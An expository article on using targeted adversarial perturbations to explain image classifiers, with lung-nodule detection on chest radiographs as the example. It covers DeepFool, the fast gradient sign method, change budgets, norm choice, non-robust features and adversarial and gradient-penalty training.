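# Adversarial Examples as Explanations of Image Classifiers, with Medical Imaging as the Example

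## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what an explanation should do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by calculation, to change a neural network's output. Most people who study adversarial examples regard them as a security problem, because an image that looks unchanged to a person can receive a completely different label. The same calculation can also serve as an explanation. If a program reports a nodule (a small spot that may be a tumour) on a chest X-ray, one can compute the slight alteration that would make it report no nodule. The difference between the two images is evidence of what the program responds to. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, named this use of adversarial examples and tried it on photographs and chest X-rays.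 They thought the existing ways of explaining a network's decisions were inadequate, and doubts about reliability had made medicine and other sensitive fields slow to adopt neural networks.

### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a greyscale image as an array of numbers, one for each pixel, commonly between 0 (black) and 255 (white), as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues explain in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018), a review for radiologists. Researchers often rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function that takes the array and returns a short list of numbers, one for each class it can report.

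A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of classifier in radiology research, processes an image in layers. The first layers slide small grids of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. One grid might yield large values along vertical edges and another along outlines. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, which lets them respond to more complex patterns, and a final layer combines everything into one score per class. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights, of which there may be millions, until the outputs agree as well as possible with the labels that people gave to a set of training images. Nobody writes down what a nodule looks like, so the finished rule exists only as those weights, and people need an explanation to understand it.

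The scores, which the literature calls logits, can be any real numbers. To turn them into something that reads like a probability, the network applies the softmax function. If zᵢ is the score of class i, then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Every pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and together they add up to 1. With two classes, a score of 3 for "nodule" and 1 for "no nodule" gives 88% and 12%. Scores of 13 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference between scores matters. (Nothing in the formula guarantees that 88% of such patients have a nodule; it is a "probability" in form only.)

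Softmax also magnifies moderate shifts in scores. Woods and colleagues work through an example with 1,000 classes. If one class has a score of 10 and the other 999 have 0, softmax gives that class a probability of 95.7%. If its score falls to 3.8 and another class's rises to 6.2, its probability drops to 2.9% and the other class's rises to 32.1%.

### The gradient of a score

The derivative of the "nodule" score with respect to one pixel, ∂z/∂xₖ, is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every pixel in the image.

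Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to read off directly, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the derivative for each pixel is just its weight. If the weight is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, whatever the rest of the image contains. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x a linear function approximates it:

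z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σₖ (∂z/∂xₖ) δₖ.

Here δ is the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. A derivative of large magnitude marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect on the score, and its sign shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. Backpropagation, the method used in training, computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network, but here the image can be changed instead of the weights. The approximation gets worse as δ grows.

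The choice between score and probability also matters. Simonyan and colleagues note that a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of the other classes, so they used the raw score when they wanted images typical of a single class. In the two-class radiograph problem, the probability of "no nodule" rises if its own score rises or if the "nodule" score falls.

### Adversarial examples

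Until 2013 it was reasonable to assume that a network which classified an image correctly would also classify its near neighbours correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed otherwise, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the counterexamples. They took an image x and a label t of their own choosing and looked for the smallest δ such that

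f(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ still between 0 and 1,

where f is the label that the network assigns. For each network and each sample they studied they found such a δ, and it was hard to see. One set of pictures shows assorted photographs that the network AlexNet first labelled correctly and, after the change, labelled "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 in root-mean-squared terms (RMSE), a scale on which 0 is no change and 1 is the change from an all-black to an all-white image. That comes to fewer than two of the 255 grey levels.

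Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable to a person, yet accuracy stayed at 51%, while computed changes of about 0.06 brought it to zero. The perturbations also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit data into two halves, trained a network on each, and applied perturbations computed for the first network, scaled up to a size of 0.1, to the second. The second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This suggests that part of the pattern comes from the data and not only from one network's weights, which matters for anyone who hopes to learn from a perturbation.

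Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can have large effects because deep networks are too linear. Early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. If every pixel in a weighted sum shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum in the same direction. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the sum moves by εmn. For example, an image patch of 256 × 256 pixels has n = 65,536. With an invented average weight of m = 0.01 and a shift of ε = 0.007, a single pixel adds only about 0.00007, but the total is about 4.6. If "nodule" led "no nodule" by 2 points, a change of that size against it would leave it 2.6 points behind, and its probability would fall from 88% to 7%.

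This reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) with respect to the image, keeps only the signs, and adds ε times those signs to the pixels. In the best-known demonstration, which the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, a network labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon". The value of ε was 0.007, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the network's confidence in the wrong answer was 99.3%.

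Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For such a model, their fast gradient sign method gives the exact worst-case perturbation, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation accurately reflects the model, but it is hard to use as an explanation because a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

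In this form, the fast gradient sign method is untargeted, meaning that it makes the correct label less likely without specifying which wrong label results. A targeted change is made toward a label chosen in advance, as in the ostrich pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted version as the weaker attack, since one could instead run a targeted search for every wrong label and keep the closest result. An attacker may accept any error, but someone who wants an explanation usually needs to choose the target, because it determines which question the result answers (such as "why a nodule and not clear lung?"). With two classes there is only one wrong label, but one can still choose whether to change the image toward the opposite answer or toward a higher probability of the present one. The second kind of change is not an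 attack, because the answer stays the same, though the calculation is nearly identical.

Adversarial examples remain a problem for image classifiers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), still describes the available defences as largely empirical and limited, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that most convolutional networks are vulnerable.

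### What to ask of an explanation

A radiologist whose software reports "nodule, 88%" may first want to know which part of the image led to that result. Much of the research on explaining image classifiers addresses this question. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) defines the problem as assigning each pixel a relevance score for a given class. Laid over the image, the scores form a heat map. But the marked region may contain a round spot, the edge of a rib and a blood vessel, and location alone doesn't show which of these affected the result, or whether its brightness, outline or texture mattered. Woods and colleagues complain that heat maps give little more than a rough silhouette.

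One can also ask what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey about search engines whose definitions apply more widely, calls an answer to this question a contrastive explanation, meaning an example that differs slightly from the input and gets a contrasting prediction. A targeted adversarial example fits that description. If a person can interpret the difference, it also partly meets the other requests, because it has a location in the image and a visible form.

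An explanation can be good in two separate senses, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction for language models, and it has since become standard elsewhere. Another definition of faithfulness, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), adds that a faithful explanation need not contain the correct argument for the task, because the model may not have used it.

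For radiographs, a faithful explanation can be very different from a plausible one. Suppose a network has learned to report disease whenever a certain hospital's marker appears in the corner of the film, because most of the sick patients came from that hospital. A feature like this, which predicts the label without being a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. A faithful explanation would point to the marker, which a doctor would find absurd. An explanation that outlined a nodule would look excellent to the doctor but would be false, because the network relied on the marker. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

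Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out the most obvious test, which is to ask experts whether an explanation is good. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works. They don't expect any method to be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies and so must fail somewhere. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

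One advantage of an altered image under this standard is that anyone can run the network on it and check that the output changes. If it does, the alteration is enough to change the output. It is harder to establish whether the original output depended on the same features.

### Nodules on a chest radiograph

A lung nodule is a roundish spot of denser tissue, by convention no more than 3 cm across. Many are harmless scars or old infections, but some are early cancers, so a missed one can be costly. They are easy to miss because a radiograph flattens the whole depth of the chest into a single picture. Ribs, collarbones, heart and blood vessels overlap the lungs, and a small nodule may differ only faintly in brightness from its surroundings or lie behind a bone. A vessel that happens to run towards the viewer can also pass for a nodule. (Woods and colleagues describe nodules as dark shadows;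 on the usual display, where bone is white, they look light.)

Woods and colleagues used 247 radiographs from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, of which 154 have a single nodule whose position experts marked. Their classifier sorts patches of 256 × 256 pixels, roughly 4.5 cm square, into "nodule" and "no nodule", with benign and malignant nodules grouped together. For a full radiograph, the detection program outputs five candidate points and scores a hit if the centre of the nodule lies within 2.5 cm of any of them. That margin is wide on a human chest, so a program could score a hit by responding to a rib crossing next to the nodule, and its five points would look the same as if it had responded to the nodule itself.

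An adversarial explanation is an attempt to tell such cases apart. It starts from a radiograph that the network classifies as "nodule". One gradient-guided search looks for a slightly altered version that the network classifies as "no nodule", and another looks for one to which it assigns an even higher probability of a nodule. A person then compares the altered images with the original. If the first search has faded out a round spot and the second has sharpened its rim, the network evidently responds to something like what a radiologist would call a nodule. If the changes fall on the rib, or on lettering at the edge of the film, there is reason to distrust the classification. If the difference is a faint speckle with no recognisable shape, as with the 3s and 7s, the radiologist learns almost nothing from it. This is the usual result with an ordinary network.

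## Finding the smallest change that alters the output

Whether the search returns a faded nodule or a faint speckle depends on the network, but also on how one measures the size of a change. The problem is the one that Szegedy and colleagues posed: minimise ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation, subject to the network giving the chosen label t and every pixel staying within its range. The commonest measure of size is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. (RMSE is this length divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so for images of one size the two always agree on which perturbation is smaller.)

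A patch of 256 × 256 pixels can be treated as a point in a space with 65,536 dimensions, one per pixel. The decision boundary divides that space into images that the network labels "nodule" and images that it labels "no nodule". The smallest change that alters the label is the shortest straight line from the patch to the other side. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) describes the smallest perturbation as pointing directly to the nearest decision boundary.

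### The exact answer for a linear score

Let f(x) be the "nodule" score minus the "no nodule" score for an image x. The network reports a nodule when f(x) is positive, and the boundary is the set of images where f(x) = 0. Suppose first that f is linear, so f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel, w·x is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant.

Adding δ to the image changes f by w·δ. To reach the boundary, δ must therefore satisfy w·δ = −f(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that |w·δ| is never more than ‖w‖‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can do the job. One of exactly that length can do it only if it is parallel to w. Setting δ = cw gives c‖w‖² = −f(x), and hence

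δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

The smallest change follows the perpendicular from the image to the boundary, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its search method on it. Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, in the direction that narrows the gap between the two class scores. The formula gives a change that only reaches the boundary, where the scores are equal, so *DeepFool* lengthens the change by 2% to cross the boundary.

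A patch with f(x) = 2 has a nodule probability of 88%. If all 65,536 weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, then ‖w‖² is 65,536 × 0.0001, or about 6.55. Each pixel then changes by 2 × 0.01 / 6.55, or about 0.003, which is less than one grey level (1/255). If instead only the 400 pixels of a nodule have nonzero weights, each of size 0.1, then ‖w‖² is 400 × 0.01 = 4. Those pixels change by 2 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, and the rest of the patch stays the same.

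The two perturbations have similar RMSEs, 0.0031 and 0.0039, but a person could see only the second. Both are exact solutions to the same problem, so a better search would not make the first one visible. It is invisible because the classifier spreads its weight thinly over the whole patch.

### Searching with a real network

A network's boundary is curved, and no formula gives the shortest route to it. DeepFool reaches the boundary by repeatedly treating the network as linear. It computes f and its gradient at the current image, applies the formula above with the gradient in place of w, moves the image by the result, and repeats until the label changes.

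With more than two classes, each alternative label has its own such distance, which is the gap between its score and the current label's score divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. The nearest alternative may not be the class with the second-highest score, because a class with a much lower score can have one that rises steeply as the image changes. An untargeted search looks for the nearest alternative, while a targeted search looks for the class the user chose.

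On a network for small colour photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool method found perturbations that averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector. The earlier optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with about one second for DeepFool. The one-step fast gradient sign method was faster still, but its perturbations were about five times as long. DeepFool is greedy and, like any practical search through a deep network, isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so a smaller one might also flip the label.

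Another approach folds both aims into one quantity. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues describe the version by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x′ is the altered input, y′ the output wanted and d a distance. One minimises this, raises λ, and minimises again until the output is close enough to y′. Carlini and Wagner's attack also pursues the two aims at once. Woods and colleagues started from that attack but made the two aims take turns, which they found balanced them better and gave smaller perturbations. Their Algorithm 1 starts with δ = 0 and goes through the following steps 450 times:

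1. Add δ to the image and clip any pixel that falls outside the permitted range.
2. Run the network and apply softmax to get the class probabilities s.
3. Check whether s satisfies a goal, such as "the label has changed".
4. If it does not, compute the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels, and rescale this gradient to a fixed length, η = 0.55.
5. If it does, save δ if it is the shortest so far, and use 2δ (the gradient of the squared length of δ) in place of the network's gradient, so that the next move shrinks the perturbation.
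6. Take a step against whichever gradient step 4 or 5 supplied, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9.

At the end the algorithm returns the shortest δ that met the goal.

The rescaling in step 4 matters because softmax flattens out when a network is confident. In a two-class problem, the derivative of the probability p with respect to the lead is p(1 − p), which is about 0.1 when p is 88% but only 0.0001 when p is 99.99%. A search that followed the raw gradient would therefore hardly move from a confidently classified image. Rescaling makes the first step 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 long, however confident the network is. Momentum carries over nine-tenths of the previous move, so steps in a constant direction build up to ten times that length. In the 400-pixel example, where δ must reach a length of 1, the search would reach the boundary after about 27 steps.

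The remaining steps would gain very little in that linear example, but they are useful when the boundary is curved. Each time δ shrinks back across the boundary, it no longer meets the goal, so the search pushes it out again along a newly computed gradient and may cross at a point nearer to the original image.

For measuring how easily a network can be fooled, Woods and colleagues use the goal

g_adv(s, c) = 1 if s_c − max_{j≠c} s_j < 0, and 0 otherwise,

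where c is the correct class. The goal is met as soon as any other class overtakes c. With two classes, this untargeted goal does the work of a targeted one.

### A change budget in place of the minimum

For explanations Woods and colleagues gave up the strict minimum. The decision boundary often lay so close to the image that the change needed to cross it was too slight to reveal any feature. They fixed the amount of change in advance and looked for the perturbation of that size with the greatest effect on the output. The goal becomes

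g_explain+(δ; ρ) = 1 if ‖δ‖ > ρ, and 0 otherwise,

where ρ is the change budget in RMSE. The class probabilities have dropped out of the test. The search raises the probability of a selected class until the perturbation exceeds the budget, shrinks it a little, and pushes again. The counterpart, g_explain−, uses the same budget but lowers the probability of the selected class.

Geometrically, the alternation moves δ along the surface of a sphere of radius ρ around the original image. The gradient usually pushes δ partly outwards and partly sideways, and shrinking pulls it straight back towards the centre, so δ slides sideways. It stops where the gradient points directly outwards and no sideways move would raise the probability further.

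For a linear score, the most effective perturbation of any given length is parallel to w, so a larger budget ρ yields the same pattern with more contrast. In a network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, and the pattern changes with it. Woods and colleagues show this with a photograph of an animal's face from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. They raise ρ from 0 to 0.2, at which the typical change is 51 grey levels. New features appear at different values of ρ, so the features do not all strengthen in step.

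When the target was "dog", a network trained only with adversarial training relied on a small dog-like feature around the nostrils. Two other robust networks, whose training also penalised large gradients, used the shading of the whole face and turned the left side of the picture into part of a larger dog. Woods and colleagues suggest that most dog pictures in the training set show the whole animal. This could be checked by counting those pictures. When the target was "cat", the search reshaped the shading on the left of the face into a cat, and they think this shading is a likely reason the networks mistakenly leaned towards "cat".

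These budgets are large compared with the distance to the boundary. Woods and colleagues consider an RMSE of 0.013 generally indistinguishable from no change, and their most robust CIFAR-10 network did no better than guessing against attacks of about 0.07. They made their explanations with budgets of 0.075, 0.1 and 0.15. The pictures therefore tend to show images well past the boundary rather than the smallest change that would alter the output. Some of what appears at a high ρ may have had no part in the original classification, which would limit what a perturbation can show about the features a network relies on.

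Fixing the size of the change allows a fair comparison between target classes. Woods and colleagues took a picture of a cat that the network had classified correctly and altered it in two ways, once to look more like a cat and once to look more like a truck, with the same RMSE each time. The network assigned the first altered image a probability of 31% for "cat" and the second a probability of 57% for "truck". They conclude that the original, although labeled "cat", was much closer to images that the network strongly associates with trucks than to images it strongly associates with cats.

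Other researchers arrived at much the same formulation. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) also maximises the network's confidence in a target class under a fixed budget. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, adopt that version over the penalised one because λ has no direct interpretation, whereas a budget does. They write it as

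maximise log p(t | x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1,

and run the search five times from random starting points, 75 steps each, since a single run can settle on a poor answer. A fixed budget can also be too small. In one of their examples no change within the budget could turn a paddle into a convincing bearskin hat. They think it best to let the user vary the budget and watch the image change, because a slight alteration is enough for some images while others need a large change of colour or shape. That seems a sensible rule for radiographs too, since any single value of ρ is arbitrary.

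### Choosing the target

The same image can yield very different explanations under one budget. Woods and colleagues set ρ to 0.075 for a photograph of a sandwich. Raising the "donut" score put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle, and lowering it removed the round outline. Raising the "sandwich" score brought out the filling, with what may be peppers or tomatoes and the beginnings of lettuce, and lowering it smoothed the texture of the bun. Raising the "horse" score gave the sandwich legs and turned a textured area in the corner into a saddle.

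The search always returns something, even when the target class has little to do with the image. If the target for an image classified as a sandwich is "horse", the result shows more about what the network associates with horses than about why it chose "sandwich". A more relevant target is a class that the network came close to choosing or one that a doctor would seriously consider.

In the two-class radiograph problem, the only choice is whether to remove the finding or strengthen it, and searching for a change that raises the probability of "no nodule" is the same as searching for one that lowers the probability of "nodule". With a third class, such as pneumonia, the two searches are no longer the same, because the probability of "nodule" can fall when either of the other two rises. Someone who wants to know why the network reported a nodule and not pneumonia has to make pneumonia the target.

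Some researchers describe these searches in terms borrowed from medicine. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) defines a pertinent positive as a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient to justify a classification, and a pertinent negative as a factor whose absence is necessary for it. In its medical example, sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because the diagnosis depends on the patient not having them.

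Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Ultrasound Diagnosis of COVID-19*, applied the terms "pertinent negative" and "pertinent positive" to adversarial perturbations. They trained networks on 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos to distinguish COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs. For each frame, they computed a perturbation δ_max that raises the loss on the correct label as much as possible and a perturbation δ_min that lowers it as much as possible, both of limited Euclidean length. If the network classified the frame correctly, δ_max contains the pertinent negatives, which are features that would push the frame into another class if added, and δ_min contains the pertinent positives, which are features that support the correct class. If the network was wrong, the roles are reversed, so δ_max increases its confidence in the wrong class and δ_min contains the changes needed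 for a correct classification.

In some frames that a robust network had correctly labelled COVID-19, δ_max added pocket-like shapes, which appear in many of the bacterial pneumonia images. In healthy lungs that the network had labelled diseased, δ_min toned down the particular features that had misled it. The patterns from standard networks were mostly more diffuse. The evidence is a handful of frames, and Roberts and Tsiligkaridis had not yet asked radiologists to comment. Their method also requires the correct label, which a clinic does not have for a new patient. The clinic would have to use the network's own answer instead, and the two perturbations would then only weaken or strengthen that answer.

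The medical terms fit only loosely. A perturbation can erase features as well as add them, and in one correctly labelled ultrasound frame δ_max removed some pockets and fused others together. On a radiograph, changing "nodule" to "no nodule" should mostly mean erasing something, so "pertinent negative" would be an odd name for that change. "Pertinent positive" is a more serious mismatch because the original definition requires it to be sufficient, but δ_min strengthens some features and leaves everything else in the image, so it cannot show that those features would have been enough alone. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) separates the two terms for a similar reason. It argues that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual (an altered input that gets a different answer), but it treats finding a pertinent positive as a separate optimisation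 problem.

### How the norm affects the result

Euclidean length is one of several ways to measure δ. These measures are called norms, and each is labeled by a number p. L2 is Euclidean length, L1 is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that change.

For a linear classifier, the choice of norm determines how the change is distributed across pixels. Minimising the Lp norm for a p above 1 changes each pixel in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1), a form of the general formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give. With L2 the power is 1, so a pixel with ten times the weight changes ten times as much. At p = 1.5 the power is 2, so it changes a hundred times as much. As p goes to infinity the power goes to 0, and every pixel with a nonzero weight changes by the same amount,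 as in the fast gradient sign method.

To see this in grey levels, combine the two earlier examples. The 400 nodule pixels have weights of size 0.1, all the other pixels have weights of size 0.01, and f(x) is again 2. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is then:

| Norm | Change to each nodule pixel (grey levels) | Change to each other pixel (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
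| L2 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| L1.5 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| L1 | 12.8 if spread evenly | 0 |
| L0 | as much as the pixel limits allow, in 20 or more of the 400 | 0 |

Every row uses the same classifier. Under L∞ nobody would see the nodule change, while under L1.5 the change would stand out against a nearly constant background. Under L1, the smallest change could either fade the whole nodule slightly or blacken a few of its pixels, because all 400 pixels have equal weight and the total change is the same. If the weights were unequal, the smallest L1 change would alter only the pixels with the largest weights until they reached black or white.

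*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends L0 on the ground that people can attend to only a limited number of features. This argument works for features like a person's income but not for pixels, because a radiologist sees 400 darkened pixels as one faded nodule and 20 black ones as dirt on the film. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, object to L0 because it counts a change too faint to see as heavily as an obvious one.

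Experiments agree fairly well with the linear calculation. On a robust network for photographs, Boreiko and colleagues found that L2 altered the background as well as the object, and that L1 turned single pixels into unnatural extreme colours. They chose L1.5 as a compromise and asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge the three versions of 94 images. The participants found the images realistic in 38.2% of cases for L1.5, 33.8% for L2 and 23.5% for L1. They judged the changes subtle yet understandable in 49.1%, 41.5% and 34.7% of cases, respectively. L1.5 and L2 were nearly equal in how often participants thought the change introduced meaningful features of the target class, at 63.1% and 64.0%. The choice between L1.5 and L2 therefore seems to affect how realistic and subtle the change looks more than whether people recognise features of the target class.

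Duhme and colleagues then varied p between 1 and 2 in small steps, using nine network designs and four sets of photographs. To make the attacks comparable, they set each attack's strength to cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal value. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between concentrating the change on few pixels and keeping it smooth, though the best value varied with the network and the images. They measured the shape of the perturbations but did not test whether people understood them, and none of the images were medical.

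Woods and colleagues used L2 throughout, in the form of RMSE. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis also chose L2, because its perturbations are generally smoother than those of L∞. They can also be more noticeable, but that is no drawback in an explanation. The search can also penalise roughness directly or confine the change to a mask. However, a better norm is not enough to produce meaningful changes with an ordinary network. When Boreiko and colleagues ran their L1.5 search on a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, its confidence in the target class became high without any meaningful change to the picture.

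## Why ordinary networks yield noise and robust networks yield visible features

An ordinary network can become confident of a new class without any visible change to the picture because much of what it has learned is patterns too faint for people to see. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a small mathematical model to show how such patterns can make a classifier both very accurate and very fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) then looked for these patterns in real photographs.

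### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on this average, since the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases.

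An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.08 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.04y to −0.04y, and the average then gives the wrong answer more than 99.99% of the time. The strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.92, so a classifier that uses it alone stays 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their model, any classifier with error rate e on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most e × p/(1 − p), or 19e here. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs therefore can't be more than 19% accurate under attack, and more training data would not help.

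The accurate classifier spreads its weight over many weak features, much as the earlier one spread its weight over all 65,536 pixels. Its explanation looks like noise because each weak feature shifts by only about 0.04, against a natural variation of 1. When a classifier uses the strong feature instead, the search has to push that one feature from 1 to below 0, a change anyone could see.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it is. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an adversary chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

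E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up useful non-robust features as readily as robust ones, such as ears and tails.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They chose a target class t for each picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify the picture as t, and labelled it t. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", with nothing a person could see to justify the label. A new network trained on these pictures still classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class, since nothing else connected the pictures with their labels.

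They also tried the reverse, removing the non-robust features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until both produced the same response in a robust network's last internal layer. An ordinary network trained on the altered pictures was accurate and also fairly robust, though its training included no attacks. When they used an ordinary network instead of a robust one to make the altered pictures, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

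On this account, the speckle from an ordinary network can be a faithful explanation, even though it is useless to a radiologist. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that better explanation methods alone can't produce explanations that are both readable and faithful. Smoothing the speckle into something recognisable would hide patterns that the network uses, so one has to train the network differently.

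Not every adversarial perturbation contains a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations, constructed by another researcher, that teach a new network nothing it can apply to normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, because a network should be able to learn good general representations from them if they were as useful as natural ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many perturbations are small parts of features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A patch of speckle on a radiograph could therefore be a real but invisible sign, a fragment of a nodule's rim, or an accident of training, and a person can't tell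 which by looking.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the network gains from a fragile pattern. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an adversary could make:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the average runs over images x with labels y, and ε limits the size of the perturbation δ. The procedure alternates between the two parts. It first holds the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the pixels to find a δ that raises the loss. Then it holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, still with the correct label. Woods and colleagues took seven steps of length ε/7 to find each perturbation, which makes training several times slower than usual.

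If a network gives weight to a pattern that δ can reverse, the inner maximisation will reverse it, and the pattern then counts as evidence for the wrong class. The loss falls when the network drops that pattern and uses one that survives the perturbation. In the model with 10,000 weak features, adversarial training moves the weight onto the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues add that people are also insensitive to small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore such changes should have more in common with human vision. They found that the gradients of robust networks match what people notice in a picture much better than those of ordinary networks.

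### Penalising the gradient

Woods and colleagues took a more direct route, which needs no adversary during training. They add a term to the loss that penalises large derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels:

L_adv = (ψ / KN) Σₖ Σⱼ |∂y_{vₖ}/∂xⱼ|^z.

Here N is the number of input values, K is the number of class scores drawn at random for each image (v₁ to v_K), and ψ is the strength of the penalty. The exponent z was normally 2, which squares the derivatives. Penalising all 1,000 scores of a large classifier would take 1,000 extra backward passes per image, but drawing one score per image worked as well as drawing eight.

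The penalty makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in each training image. If it makes the derivatives ten times smaller, the coordinated shift that moved the score by 4.6 in the earlier example moves it by 0.46. Woods and colleagues checked such an estimate on an ordinary network for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They calculated from the average derivative that attacks of the size they observed should shift the scores of the true and target classes by less than 50.7 in total, and the measured shift averaged 26.1.

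The ordinary classification loss prevents the network from reducing the penalty just by shrinking all its scores, which would leave the decision boundary where it was. This loss stays high unless the correct class scores clearly above the others. The scores must therefore change somewhere, and they incur the least penalty by changing between the training images, away from the flattened regions around them.

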